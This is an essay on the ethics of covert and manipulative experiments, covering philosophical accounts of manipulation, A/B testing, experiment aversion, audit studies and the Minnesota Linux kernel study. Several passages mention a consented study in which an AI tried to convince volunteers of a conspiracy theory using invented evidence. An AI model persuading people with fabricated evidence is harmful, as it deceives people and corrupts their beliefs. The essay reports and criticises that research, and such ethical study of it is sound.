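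On stricter versions of the idea, manipulation bypasses reason altogether. Subliminal advertising would do this if it worked as well as people imagine. But Janice presumably thought hard about her parents' fears before she cancelled, so her father did not bypass her reason. A looser version would count any influence that doesn't work through reasons as manipulation, but this would include frightening pictures of the dangers of smoking, and even the suit a man wears to an interview. Sunstein's word "sufficiently" places his version between the two, but he leaves others to decide how much is enough.

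In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), the philosopher Moti Gorin argued that people can manipulate others while engaging their reason. He imagines a politician who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious votes. The politician needs his audience to reason, because they must infer that he is like them and that this is a good reason to vote for him.

In Gorin's most extreme case, Jacques believes in God and is convinced that without God his life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the best available arguments against God's existence, hoping that Jacques will kill himself. James uses no falsehood or pretence about the arguments. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself. Gorin concludes that someone can manipulate another person by giving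 only good reasons or sound arguments.

Gorin considers the reply that Jacques's reasoning did fail, because reason is supposed to connect people with the reasons they really have, and an argument against God's existence is not a good reason to die. But Gorin rejects every version of the view that manipulation must bypass or subvert reason. One could also argue that James did something monstrous without manipulating anyone, since a lecturer could innocently present the same arguments in a seminar. But the lecturer and James would have chosen those arguments for different reasons.

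### Indifference to whether people see good reasons

On Klenk's own account, a person acts manipulatively if he wants someone to do, think or feel something and chooses his method without caring whether it shows her any reasons to do so. This can be true even if he cares a good deal about whether she has such reasons.

Klenk first described this as careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he dropped the label because it suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan carefully. He now speaks of indifference. Gorin defends a similar view, that manipulators deliberately use a kind of influence that doesn't track reasons. James fits both descriptions if he picked his arguments only because they would work on Jacques, and would have used a forged letter from a bishop if that would have worked better.

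The main difficulty with Klenk's account is that it counts so much as manipulation. A mother who turns putting on a coat into a race doesn't care whether the race shows her small son that it is cold outside, so by Klenk's definition she is manipulating him. Klenk accepts such results and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong, and that parents often have good reason for it. The reply is consistent, but it means that calling an experiment manipulative no longer implies that anything is wrong with it. Critics of an experiment would also have to explain why the experimenters' particular indifference is objectionable.

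Ordinary A/B testing fits his account uncomfortably well, because managers who keep whichever version sells more are choosing by effect alone. "Delivered by Friday" might win because many customers need shoes for the weekend, in which case the message gave them a reason to buy. An orange button might also win, although it gives them no reason. The managers would adopt either winner without asking whether it gave customers a reason.

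### The same five tests under each account

Five tests show where the accounts agree and where they don't.

- **Button colours.** The shop compares green and orange "Buy" buttons.
- **A filtered feed.** A social media site hides some cheerful posts to see whether readers' moods change.
- **A false identity.** A researcher joins an online debate about rent control and pretends to be a landlord who has changed his mind. His arguments are otherwise accurate.
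- **Persuasion with consent.** Volunteers agree to talk to an AI that will try to change their minds, knowing that it may invent evidence.
- **A fictitious application.** A researcher sends an employer two invented job applications, identical except for the name, to see which gets an interview.

None of these philosophers judged exactly these five tests, so the verdicts below apply their definitions of manipulation to the treatment alone.

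| Test | Hidden influence | Faulty states (Noggle) | Reason not engaged (Sunstein) | Indifference (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button colours | No | No | Barely | Yes, if the shop simply keeps the colour that sells more |
| Filtered feed | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| False identity | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Persuasion with consent | Mostly no | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Fictitious application | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly no |

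The accounts come closest to agreeing that the filtered feed is manipulation. Readers can't easily discover the missing posts, and the site gives them nothing to think about that would justify a change of mood. There is some doubt under Noggle's account, because every feed leaves things out and nobody can say what the right selection would be. But a site that hides good news to affect people's moods chooses what to show for a reason unconnected with anything in their lives.

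An experimenter might say that she isn't trying to make people feel or believe anything, only to find out whether they will. This is a good defence of the fictitious application, because the researcher doesn't push the employer towards either candidate and wants her to judge as she normally would. The defence is weak for the filtered feed, because hiding cheerful posts is a way of lowering someone's mood, even if the experimenter would be just as pleased to learn that it doesn't work. Similarly, when researchers toss a coin to decide whether an AI should argue for or against a conspiracy theory, a participant who gets the argument for it is still subjected to an attempt to convince her.

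The false landlord resembles Gorin's politician. Readers may weigh every argument carefully, but they also give weight to the experience he invented. It is unclear whether this is manipulation under Sunstein's account, because he distinguishes manipulation from deception and might call this a lie, which would still be wrong.

Volunteers who agree to be persuaded know that someone is trying to influence them and that the evidence may be false. They don't know which claims are false, so part of the influence stays hidden. Participants in the actual conspiracy study got a vaguer warning, so that study comes closer to manipulation.

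Accounts of manipulation are most evenly divided on the fictitious job application. The researcher makes the employer believe that the applicants exist, but doesn't interfere with how the employer judges them. The concealment is easier to assess, because the employer would stop reading if she knew there was nobody to hire. She would object to the lie and the wasted time, not to any attempt to change her mind about whom to interview.

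Given disagreements like these, some philosophers doubt that manipulation can be defined. Shlomo Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) raises this doubt after reviewing the main attempts, and his own theory treats manipulation as a matter of degree with no sharp boundary. Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying which feature of an influence prompted the charge of manipulation and asking whether that feature is a problem. This is good advice for a review board, because its members can object to a false claim about stock, or to a secret attempt to make people sad, without first agreeing on what all manipulation has in common.

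### Would it work if people knew, and would they mind?

A simpler test is whether the influence would fail if people knew about it. The philosopher Alan Strudler held a similar view. He thought it was manipulation to change a person's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because she is unaware of it. The invented shortage is an example, since shoppers who know the warehouse is full won't hurry to buy shoes.

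However, some influences still work after they are disclosed. Klenk describes a woman called Zaire who works in online marketing and has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how and why the advertisers are targeting her. She begins to doubt her decision anyway, so if they are manipulating her, her knowledge hasn't protected her.

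A study may need secrecy for its influence to work or only for its measurements to be accurate, and the two are easy to confuse. Customers who had heard about the button test might look at the buttons more carefully, which would spoil the figures, but the orange button would still stand out. The word study also needs secrecy, although nobody is trying to influence the volunteers. A board should therefore ask whether the treatment would stop working if people knew about it. If so, that is strong evidence of manipulation, at least when the treatment is meant to change what people decide. A treatment that would work even if people knew about it may still be manipulative.

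Another suggested criterion, that a test is manipulative if the people in it would object on learning about it, is too broad, because people object to many things besides manipulation. It is still worth finding out whether they would object. A customer may resent having helped a psychologist without being asked, even if the psychologist only compared two colours. Klenk notes that people generally dislike not knowing how others treat them, even when they have evidence that they are better off for it.

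People may also approve of manipulation that turned out well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Her friend Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. She may well thank him later, but an honest way to help would still have been better. Approval can also depend on what happens afterwards, as it probably did for the subjects Milgram reassured.

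So people's objections to an experiment are better evidence that researchers should have asked for their consent than that researchers manipulated them. Asking people exactly what they object to helps to tell whether they were manipulated.

### From learning about people to steering them

Some would draw the line at how the findings are used, so that learning how people react counts as an experiment but using that knowledge to steer the same people counts as manipulation.

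Suppose the shoe shop runs the honest version of the scarcity test, showing the message only when two pairs are left. Customers who see it buy more, perhaps because they had planned to come back later. So far, the shop has given people a true and relevant fact.

The manager then notices that the message works best on people who shop after midnight, so he shows it only to them. He tells the warehouse to release each shoe two pairs at a time, which makes the message true every night. He is no longer running a test and has told no outright lies, but he is using what his customers unwittingly taught him to rush them into buying. He does this at the hour when they resist least, using a shortage he created.

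The manager would count as a manipulator under most of the accounts. The shortage misleads customers about how scarce the shoes are, and he picked his method without considering whether it would help them choose well. Joel Rudinow, in one of the earliest philosophical papers on the subject, defined manipulation as deceiving someone or playing on their supposed weakness, and the manager does both. Massimo Renzo, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, describes manipulators as using people's ability to respond to reasons against them. This fits the midnight customer well, because buying quickly would be sensible if the shortage were real.

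But steering the people in a study isn't always manipulation. If the shop finds that customers misread its returns policy, it may steer them by making the policy clearer, so that they return fewer shoes by mistake. People who were never in the study can also be manipulated. A researcher who publishes a paper on impulse buying after midnight may not steer anybody, but every shop that reads it can try to use the findings to manipulate its own customers.

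The use of the findings therefore needs to be judged separately from the test. This is hard in a company because most A/B tests are run to decide what the same users will see next, and software that automatically switches everyone to the winning version can steer them without anyone intending it. A company could ask its staff to write down before each test what they will do with each possible outcome. If they would release the winning version regardless of why it won, they have already decided to steer people by any method that works.

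### Secrets that an experimenter could defend in public

In her 1978 book *Lying*, the philosopher Sissela Bok proposed a publicity test for deception. A person who wants to justify a lie must be able to defend it openly to reasonable people, including those in the position of the deceived. Bok thought liars were too biased in their own favour to rely on their consciences alone, and that asking only colleagues who share their outlook was not enough either.

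A covert experiment could pass this test if the public knew that such experiments were run and why, even if nobody was told when one was about to start. Requiring the experimenter to tell each person beforehand would rule out all covert experiments, and a similar requirement would rule out unmarked police cars. A city can announce that its police use unmarked cars and explain why, without saying which cars they are. Drivers can then argue about the policy and vote against the people responsible, even though each car stays secret until it stops somebody.

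Experimenters can do the same by making the practice public and keeping the particular test secret for a limited time. The shop could say on its website that it often compares versions of its pages, and later publish what it learned. The psychologist's plan to invite customers months before her test would also qualify if she told them about it afterwards. Researchers could say publicly that they send invented applications to employers, who still couldn't tell which ones were invented. In each case, the experimenter can explain the temporary secrecy to the people it affects.

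The invented shortage fails this test. If the shop announced that it sometimes lies about its stock, nobody would believe its messages about stock, including the true ones. OkCupid's false match scores fail for the same reason, because admitting that some scores are inverted makes all of them less useful. Rudder willingly published the experiment afterwards, but boasting about a deception doesn't show that he could defend it to the people who would have to rely on the next score.

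The filtered feed is less clear-cut. A site could announce that it will hide a share of cheerful posts for a week at some point this year, and the treatment could still work. But the announcement would give the depressed reader a chance to object or opt out. If the site withholds the announcement because too many people would opt out, it is using secrecy to keep them in the experiment.

This use of publicity has two limits. An experimenter who only imagines the public debate may fill it with reasonable people who agree with her, so publishing the policy and waiting for responses is a much better test. Publicity also can't show that a treatment isn't manipulative, though it can expose secrecy that has no honest defence. Advertisers can announce that they play on people's insecurities, defend the practice at conferences and carry on.

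### Why manipulation and lack of consent are separate wrongs

In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, a reply to his critics, Sunstein asked people to distinguish what manipulation is, what is wrong with it and when it may be justified. The accounts of what it is agree on more than their definitions suggest. None of them makes random assignment or counting orders manipulative in itself. All of them give some reason to object when an experimenter secretly influences people's moods. None requires significant harm, as Article 5 of the EU AI Act does, so a test can be manipulative and still legal.

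Harm can't fully explain what is wrong with manipulation, because people object to it even when it benefits them. Many philosophers think manipulation is wrong because it interferes with a person's ability to make up her own mind. Sarah Buss has replied that victims still make their own choices, and that much of ordinary life, including courtship, involves manipulation that nobody minds. Others say that manipulators treat people as things. Claudia Mills wrote that, for a manipulator, reasons are "causal levers", and a bad reason may work as well as a good one.

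These explanations all concern how someone influences a decision, while consent concerns whose decision it is. A customer who finds out about the button test can complain that nobody asked her, but not that the shop tried to corrupt her judgment. A participant in the conspiracy study has the opposite complaint, because the researchers asked her and then had an AI try to convince her of something with invented evidence.

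The philosopher Sophie Gibert would disagree with part of this, because she argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. If she is correct, a volunteer who has knowingly given up her right not to be lied to has no grounds for complaint. That seems right for authorised deception and for the audience at a magic show. It is less convincing for the participants in the conspiracy study, who may not have understood from their vague warning that they were giving up anything.

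Consent can excuse manipulation, but only if the manipulation didn't produce the consent. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulated consent is invalid. If a man agrees to join a study so that the researcher will stop phoning him every night, the researcher can't use his signature on the consent form to justify the calls.

The two wrongs also need different remedies. The shop has to stop inventing shortages and ask its customers' permission to run tests, and doing one doesn't make up for not doing the other.

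## Weighing what is learned against harm and lost trust

A company that decides not to test a change often makes it anyway. Everyone then gets the change without having agreed to it, and the company learns little about whether it helped. This is the best argument for covert tests, and people who care strongly about consent have to answer it.

### The A/B illusion

Pearson Education, which sells teaching software, once gave different schools different versions of a program for maths and computer science students. Two versions showed encouraging messages while students worked on problems, and the third showed none. Critics condemned the test when the press reported it. But as Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) note in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, nobody seems to have objected to Pearson's earlier software, which gave no encouragement, and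 probably nobody would have minded if the company had added messages for everyone. In the test, the students without messages attempted more problems. If attempting more problems is a good sign, adding messages for everyone without a test would have made the program worse for all of them.

Michelle Meyer, who had agreed with Cornell about the Facebook study, named this pattern the "A/B illusion" in 2015. People judge an experiment that compares A with B more harshly than a decision to give everyone A or everyone B, even when neither A nor B is objectionable and nobody knows which is better. She calls it an illusion because the company could have given each person the same thing without an experiment, and they wouldn't have consented to that either. In a talk on the same research, Meyer (2019) argued that health systems, businesses, schools and governments often have an ethical obligation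 to experiment.

*Terracotta*, a paper about software for classroom experiments, applies the argument to teachers. A teacher who tries a new method on her whole class exposes her pupils to the same risk as an experimenter would, but she has no comparison group and judges for herself whether her idea worked.

The argument works only if both versions would be acceptable for everyone and the organisation would otherwise impose one of them without asking. It therefore applies to the shoe shop's two true delivery messages but not to OkCupid's false match scores. The same is true of the complaint about a double standard in medicine.

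### Do people object to experiments as such?

Meyer and her colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants to test whether the illusion is common. In the first, people read about a hospital director who wants to prevent infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some read that he prints the precautions on every doctor's badge, some that he hangs a poster in every treatment room, and some that he randomly assigns patients to one or the other. On a scale of appropriateness from 1 to 5, the badge scored 3.93 on average, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

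They found a similar pattern in several other settings, such as retirement plans and genetic testing, but not for basic income. The pattern was about as strong among healthcare workers as among the public. It also appeared in a story about a walk-in clinic where chance already decided which doctor, and so which drug, a patient got. But it nearly vanished when they repeated that study with another sample.

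In the four experiments whose comments the researchers analysed, 18 percent of those who read about a randomised test complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1 percent of those who read about a policy applied to everyone made that complaint, although neither version of the story mentioned consent. Others objected that the experts should already know what works.

Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn came to the opposite conclusion in *Critical Condition*, a set of six studies of corporate experiments. They found that people accepted an experiment whenever they accepted every policy in it, even if the experiment involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When people disliked one of the policies, they also disliked the experiment, but less than the policy itself.

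The two teams had asked different questions, and *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) explains the difference with desserts. Suppose 30 percent of people can't eat dairy and another 30 percent can't eat peanuts. A dessert containing either one is unacceptable to 30 percent of people, but an experiment that randomly assigns people a dairy or a peanut dessert is unacceptable to 60 percent. The experiment will get a lower average rating than either dessert, even if nobody objects to experiments themselves. Meyer's participants had each rated only one option, so her team could not tell which policy each person liked least.

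Dietvorst and his colleagues estimated this by pairing ratings from different people in seven of Meyer's nine scenarios. The experiments then scored 3.48, against 3.44 for the worse policy, and the aversion disappeared. They also objected to the hospital story, because only in the experiment does the director have two ways of saving lives and withhold one from each patient for no stated reason.

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), Meyer's team had 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment, a comparison the reanalysis could only approximate.

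| Study | What each participant rated | What the experiment was compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | One policy or the experiment | The average rating of the policies | Experiment usually rated lower |
| *Critical Condition* | The policies or the experiment | Each person's least acceptable policy | Experiment rated no lower |
| Heck and colleagues | Both policies and the experiment | Each person's least acceptable policy | Experiment rated lower in four of five scenarios |

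About 24 percent of Heck's participants called the experiment inappropriate while objecting to neither policy, so dislike of a policy can't explain their objection. But opinions were divided, with 44 percent ranking the experiment as the worst of the three options and 37 percent ranking it as the best.

Later work has not settled how general the aversion is. In *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public during the pandemic. Depending on the scenario, 28 to 57 percent rated the experiment below their least favourite treatment. The survey found no significant aversion to trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because nobody could assume that doctors already knew what worked. In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, Mažar (2023) reported seven replications with 5,200 people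 that gave insufficient evidence of a common pattern. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied that the one exact replication had reproduced the aversion, and that the other six had changed too many things at once to show why the aversion disappeared.

So a sizeable minority seem to dislike experiments as such, at least in medicine, and an outcry alone doesn't show that a test was wrong. This matters in practice, since *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian government agencies found it easier to roll out programmes with uncertain effects on a large scale than to introduce them gradually so that someone could study them. But the illusion is a poor defence of the most notorious company tests because, as Dietvorst and his colleagues point out, people had good reason to object to their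 content, such as lying to customers about their matches.

### A trial with a million users

A hypothetical example shows how much harm a test can prevent. A firm with 100 million users has a new version of its app, and there is a 30 percent chance that this version would cause serious insomnia in one user in 1,000.

If the firm launches the new version untested and it is harmful, 100,000 people lose sleep. The chance that it is harmful is 30 percent, so the expected number harmed is 30,000. If the firm first tries the new version on one million users, a harmful version hurts 1,000 of them, and the firm can then drop it. The expected number harmed is then 300.

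This assumes that the trial will reveal the harm. Suppose 5 percent of people have insomnia anyway. Among a million users there will be about 50,000 cases, and chance will typically move that number up or down by about 220, so a thousand extra cases would stand out. In a trial with only 10,000 users, the harmful version would add about ten cases to 500, too few to distinguish from chance.

| What the firm does | Expected number harmed |
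|---|---|
| Launches without a trial | 30,000 |
| Runs a trial that always reveals the harm | 300 |
| Runs a trial that misses the harm one time in ten | 3,270 |
| Runs a trial but counts only clicks, and launches | 30,000 |

The danger in the last row is the most realistic. A firm that doesn't ask about sleep will not find out about insomnia, however many users it enrols. Even the outcomes firms do measure are hard to estimate precisely. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) describes eight tests of ordinary design changes, such as rounded buttons, with a median of 2.4 million users. The tests were still too small to reliably measure effects on revenue per user in a practical amount of time.

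The sum also assumes that the firm would otherwise have launched. If the trial always reveals the harm, it reduces expected harm whenever the chance of an untested launch was above 1 percent, because the 300 people it harms are 1 percent of the 30,000 a launch would harm. Most product tests easily pass that threshold. But when a researcher invents a treatment only to study it, nobody would otherwise get it, so the comparison is between 300 people harmed and none.

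The calculation also gives no reason for secrecy. The firm could ask for two million volunteers, one in every fifty users, and give half of them the new version. The expected harm would still be 300, but to people who had accepted the risk. Rethinking Clinical Trials, a website about medical research, suggests telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and asking them to help find out. The firm could tell its users the same. A serious difficulty is that people who already sleep badly might not volunteer, so the trial could miss the harm to those most at risk. In that case, the firm could tell everyone that it was introducing the new version in stages and let them keep the old one.

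Finally, the total doesn't show who bears the harm. If the firm picks its million users at random, everybody's risk beforehand falls from three in 10,000 to three in a million, which leaves each of them better off. If it picks users in a country with weak consumer protection, they take the risk and everyone else gets the benefit. Secrecy can also hurt the people harmed further. After a launch, millions of users have the same version and may work out together that it is keeping them awake. In a covert trial, a user who complains about the app will find that his friends' version is fine, which makes the cause harder to identify.

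### The case for limits

Some critics would object even if what was learned outweighed the harm and lost trust, because people should not be treated as material for other people's purposes. The political scientist Stéphane Baele raised this objection in 2013 about trials in poor countries. He called it the instrumentalisation problem and traced it to the lack of informed consent. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* lists it among his six objections to such trials. The best reply is that a company that launches an untested product also uses its customers, and that people who rely on the product may benefit from a trial of it. That reply is fair for Pearson's students, but it doesn't apply to the shoe shop's customers if the psychologist only wants to test her theory, since they get nothing out of it.

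A second worry, which also underlies the economists' ban on deception, is that experimenters use up trust they share with others. Outside the laboratory, a secret study may also make people suspicious of companies that had no part in it. An experimenter who bears only a fraction of this harm will run more covert tests than he would if he bore all of it. Defenders can rightly reply that the evidence for lasting damage is mixed, as the experiments on deceived volunteers suggest, and that a harmful launch also destroys trust. But a covert test usually does little damage only if nobody hears about it, so an experimenter who relies on secrecy puts other people's reputations at risk.

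Operators also know far more than their subjects. The firm sees how everyone responds to both versions, while each user sees one version and doesn't know there is another. Straub's *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* responds to Tim Weiss's article about platforms that experiment on gig workers looking for jobs. A shopper can try another shop, but someone who depends on a platform for work may lose wages if it puts her in the wrong group, and may lose more if she leaves.

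Meyer argues that this power is a reason to experiment, because an organisation that decides what people get ought to find out how its decisions affect them. This would be persuasive for a hospital that changes its care as a result. But a duty to learn doesn't give an organisation the right to keep the results to itself. If the firm publishes nothing, every test increases its advantage over its users, and some of what it learns, such as the time of day when they are easiest to rush, is useful mainly against them.

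Small harms also add up across many users. If a new design wastes six seconds a day for each of a million users, nobody will notice, but together they lose nearly 1,700 hours every day. Small benefits add up in the same way, and a launch spreads any harm much further than a trial. But an average can hide what matters most, which is how the harm is distributed. When Facebook found that people wrote about one fewer positive word in a thousand, everyone might have become very slightly gloomier, or a few people much gloomier, and these outcomes are not equally bad. A reviewer should therefore ask how a test might affect the people it hurts most, and whether the firm will be able to detect that harm.

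### What users say they mind

Surveys suggest that many social media users care about being told about research. Straub reports that in a 2024 survey he conducted with colleagues, nearly 40 percent of users valued transparency most, a larger share than for any other factor, including the research's purpose and effects. Many also found it ethically troubling for researchers to use bots or send private messages. He concludes that the public should help set the rules from the start, for example through citizen juries and advisory boards.

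This seems to conflict with *Critical Condition*, in which people accepted deception and lack of consent, but both can be right. People asked what matters most about experiments may name transparency, yet not mind when they hear that a company tested two harmless versions of a page. Neither method shows how people feel when they learn that they were in the experiment themselves.

The bots and private messages differ from changes to a page because they involve approaching a user directly. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* accepts that platform tests of messages usually carry minimal risk. But it sensibly suggests that studies of sensitive topics, or ones that people might consider deceptive or manipulative, may be better run on a purpose-built website, where researchers can ask for consent or at least debrief people.

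### Borrowing the rules for deliberate infection

Sen and colleagues use the term "social challenge studies" for research that deliberately introduces risks such as deception, loss of privacy or disruption of a group. They propose judging these studies by standards like those for medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. A study that spreads false stories would count as a social challenge study, though the shop's delivery messages hardly would.

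The first standard is that no other method is adequate. Sen and her colleagues admit that this is rarely true of social research, since simulations, existing data or smaller studies are nearly always available. They ask instead whether the alternatives can provide knowledge of equal validity, scale and realism, and want researchers to record why they rejected them. But a covert test will nearly always be more realistic than an open one, so a determined researcher can always meet this standard. It would be better to ask whether the alternative is good enough for the decision that depends on the results.

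Researchers should also use the lowest effective dose. In medicine, that means the fewest germs that will give an answer. In a misinformation study, it means limiting how often and how long people see false claims, and how emotional those claims are. How researchers present a claim also matters. Sen and her colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Scott Clifford and Brian Sullivan asked survey participants 18 questions about conspiracy theories and followed them for weeks. Belief in the theories rose by 3 percent, mainly when participants were asked only to agree or disagree with a statement. The effect mostly disappeared when they could choose between the conspiracy and another explanation.

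Third parties need protection because a false story can spread from a participant to friends who never joined the study. Other treatments can also affect outsiders. *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research* describes a 1920s experiment in which a researcher encouraged people in randomly chosen districts of Chicago to vote. If such a study changed the result of an election, it would affect everyone in the city, including people in the control group.

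The last standard is to consult the community beforehand. Sen and her colleagues think this can reveal risks that researchers and review boards overlook, though they say it should not replace individual consent. Where individual consent is impossible, they want approval from the platform or its moderators.

The comparison with medicine is useful but has several limits. Nobody knows how to measure a dose of misinformation as a doctor measures a dose of virus, or what makes a group "healthy" enough to withstand it. Doctors can screen and isolate their volunteers, but a researcher who posts something online can't choose who reads it or stop them from repeating it. Doctors may also have a rescue treatment ready. In *Ethical acceptability of human challenge trials*, a survey of the American public and research staff, both groups found deliberate infection clearly more acceptable when such a treatment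 was available. False beliefs have no equivalent drug, although a corrective conversation may help.

The comparison can also make social research look too dangerous. A virus harms almost anyone who catches it, but someone who changes her mind after hearing a new argument may be better off. Many people also see more misinformation in an ordinary week than any experimenter would show them, though that doesn't justify showing them more.

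The most important difference is consent. Medical volunteers know that a doctor is going to infect them, and it is hard to imagine a review board letting him infect strangers in secret because they would behave more naturally. Sen and her colleagues allow waivers when researchers can justify them, but a study without consent lacks the safeguard that makes deliberate infection acceptable.

The standards therefore work better for open studies like the 2026 conspiracy study, whose participants had agreed to take part. Even that study fell short on another recommendation by Sen and her colleagues, to check for long-term harm, because the researchers measured the effect of their correction only on the same day.

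## Testing institutions without telling them

An employer who turns away Black applicants is unlikely to do it while a researcher is watching. If she asks his permission first, he can refuse or behave well until she leaves, so she learns nothing about how he normally hires. Customers who knew about the button test might also have distorted the results, but they had no wrongdoing to hide, which is why covert tests of institutions are easier to defend than covert tests of private people.

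Institutions also have a weaker claim to be left alone. An employer owes every applicant a fair hearing whether or not anyone checks, so he can hardly complain that a secret test kept him from hiding a breach of that duty. But a company acts through its employees, and the one who has to read the invented application may have had no part in any discrimination.

### Résumés from people who didn't exist

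In an audit study, researchers send institutions fictitious applications or requests and compare the responses. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with 4,870 invented résumés.

The researchers usually sent four résumés to each employer, two stronger and two weaker. One of each, chosen at random, got a name common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other two got names common among white Americans, such as Emily Walsh. The researchers took the first names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped any that people in Chicago didn't associate with the expected race. Then they counted how many applicants employers called back for an interview.

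| Names on the résumés | Weaker résumés | Stronger résumés | All résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-sounding | 8.50% | 10.79% | 9.65% |
| Black-sounding | 6.19% | 6.70% | 6.45% |

An applicant with a white-sounding name had to answer about 10 advertisements to get one callback, and an applicant with a Black-sounding name about 15. Differences in the résumés can't explain this, because the names were assigned to them at random. Employers that advertised themselves as "Equal Opportunity Employers" treated Black-sounding names no better than other employers did. If a researcher had openly asked these employers about their hiring, they would have described their equal-opportunity policy.

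The study measured callbacks, not job offers, and a name only suggests a person's race. It also can't show that any particular employer discriminated. Eighty-three percent of the advertisements produced no callback for anyone, and an employer who phoned one applicant out of four could have had many reasons for choosing her. A researcher can learn a good deal about hiring in two cities from results like these, but she shouldn't publish the names of firms.

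### Whose time an audit uses

Bertrand and Mullainathan discuss the limits of what their experiment could measure, but not its effect on the people who read the résumés. If each résumé took two minutes to read, employers spent about 160 hours in total, or seven minutes per employer. The callback rates also imply that employers tried to reach 392 applicants who didn't exist. An employer holding an interview slot for one of them may keep a real applicant waiting, so researchers should decline each invitation immediately.

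The time adds up in larger studies. If a researcher emails 5,000 organisations to ask how they handle complaints, and each spends six minutes replying, the replies take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work that nobody agreed to give. She would probably ask whether 1,000 emails would be enough if she had to pay for those hours, but she has little reason to when they are free.

Taking six minutes of a paid clerk's day is about as minor an imposition as a wrong-number call. It matters more if the 5,000 emails go to just 50 volunteers, who each lose ten hours, or to a benefits office where people in need are waiting for an answer. The six-minute average can also be a serious underestimate. If only one in a hundred of 5,000 recipients is alarmed and spends ten hours on the email, those 50 people add another 500 hours.

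### Questions that looked like legal threats

In 2021, researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University in the Netherlands studied how websites were applying new privacy laws. They emailed website owners under invented names to ask how the site would handle a person's request to see the data it held about them. Some emails cited a section of California's privacy law and said the sender expected a reply within 45 days.

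Many recipients thought someone was preparing to sue them. Some ran small personal sites and had no lawyer, and some paid for legal advice. California's law applied only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as $25 million in annual revenue. Many of these people therefore did not have to reply, but they had to find that out for themselves. After an outcry in December 2021, the lead researcher, Jonathan Mayer, apologised. The team stopped the study and promised to delete the responses.

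Princeton's review board had decided beforehand that the study did not involve human subjects, because its questions were about websites' practices. That may be a fair reading of the federal definition, but a small site's practices are hard to separate from its owner. The decision also meant that nobody had to consider how an anxious blogger would react to the email.

The study's aim was respectable. People have a right to know whether companies obey privacy laws, and a company that knew a researcher was asking might give a better answer than it gives its customers. The mistake was sending an email with a legal deadline to people running hobby sites, who hadn't invited it in the way an employer invites applications by advertising a job. The researchers could have written only to businesses that the law clearly covered and left out the deadline. They could also have shown the email first to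 ten owners of small websites, who would probably have told them it was frightening.

### Flawed code for Linux

In the lecture slides *Ethics in CS research*, Jonker pairs the privacy emails with another failure, in which researchers tested the community of programmers who maintain Linux, a free operating system that runs many of the world's servers and phones. Anyone can propose a change to the core of Linux, the kernel, by emailing it to the maintainers, who check it and decide whether to accept it. Some maintainers are volunteers, and others work for companies that depend on Linux.

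In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent Linux kernel maintainers small changes that looked helpful but were meant to introduce security flaws, to see whether anyone would notice. They used false identities, according to a later Linux Foundation report that the kernel developer Pavel Machek (2021) quoted in an email. According to the university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), maintainers stopped all four changes at review, and one of the four turned out to be correct.

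A leading computer security conference accepted the resulting paper. The paper's four reviewers scored it in the top 5 percent of submissions, according to *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper* (Corbet, 2021). Other researchers objected after Lu posted a summary on Twitter. Linderud and Torres-Arias, two security specialists, wrote to the conference to complain that leading kernel developers had never heard of the study and were already overburdened.

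Lu went to Minnesota's review board only after the controversy became public, according to Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021). Review boards generally don't consider computer science experiments their responsibility, and Minnesota's board confirmed that view for this kind of project. Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*, likewise described their subject as the "patching process", and a study described that way can fall outside the Common Rule.

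But this process consisted of people reading and judging emails. A researcher who handed pharmacists forged prescriptions to see whether they noticed could not credibly claim to be studying only the dispensing of medicines. The classification may also have had legal consequences. A kernel developer commenting under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) wrote that a federal grant had paid for the work.

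Michael Oakes, who was about to become Minnesota's interim head of research, agreed that the researchers should have asked permission. But he told Times Higher Education that applying review-board procedures to computer science would be misguided, and that university departments should do the checking. He had a point, since board members may not understand what a piece of code could do. But four experts in computer security had read the Linux paper and liked it, so even reviewers who know the subject evidently need to ask how a study treats people.

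In April 2021 Minnesota researchers sent the maintainers five more changes. The university says these were poor but submitted in good faith. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, took them for another experiment and banned the whole university from contributing. He told Times Higher Education that, as someone who had been "researched on", he was not happy to learn of it afterwards. Developers then rechecked all the accepted work of the paper's authors, which took 85 people, according to another comment under LWN's report. Nearly all the harm from the study came from this loss of trust, because reading four short emails takes little time.

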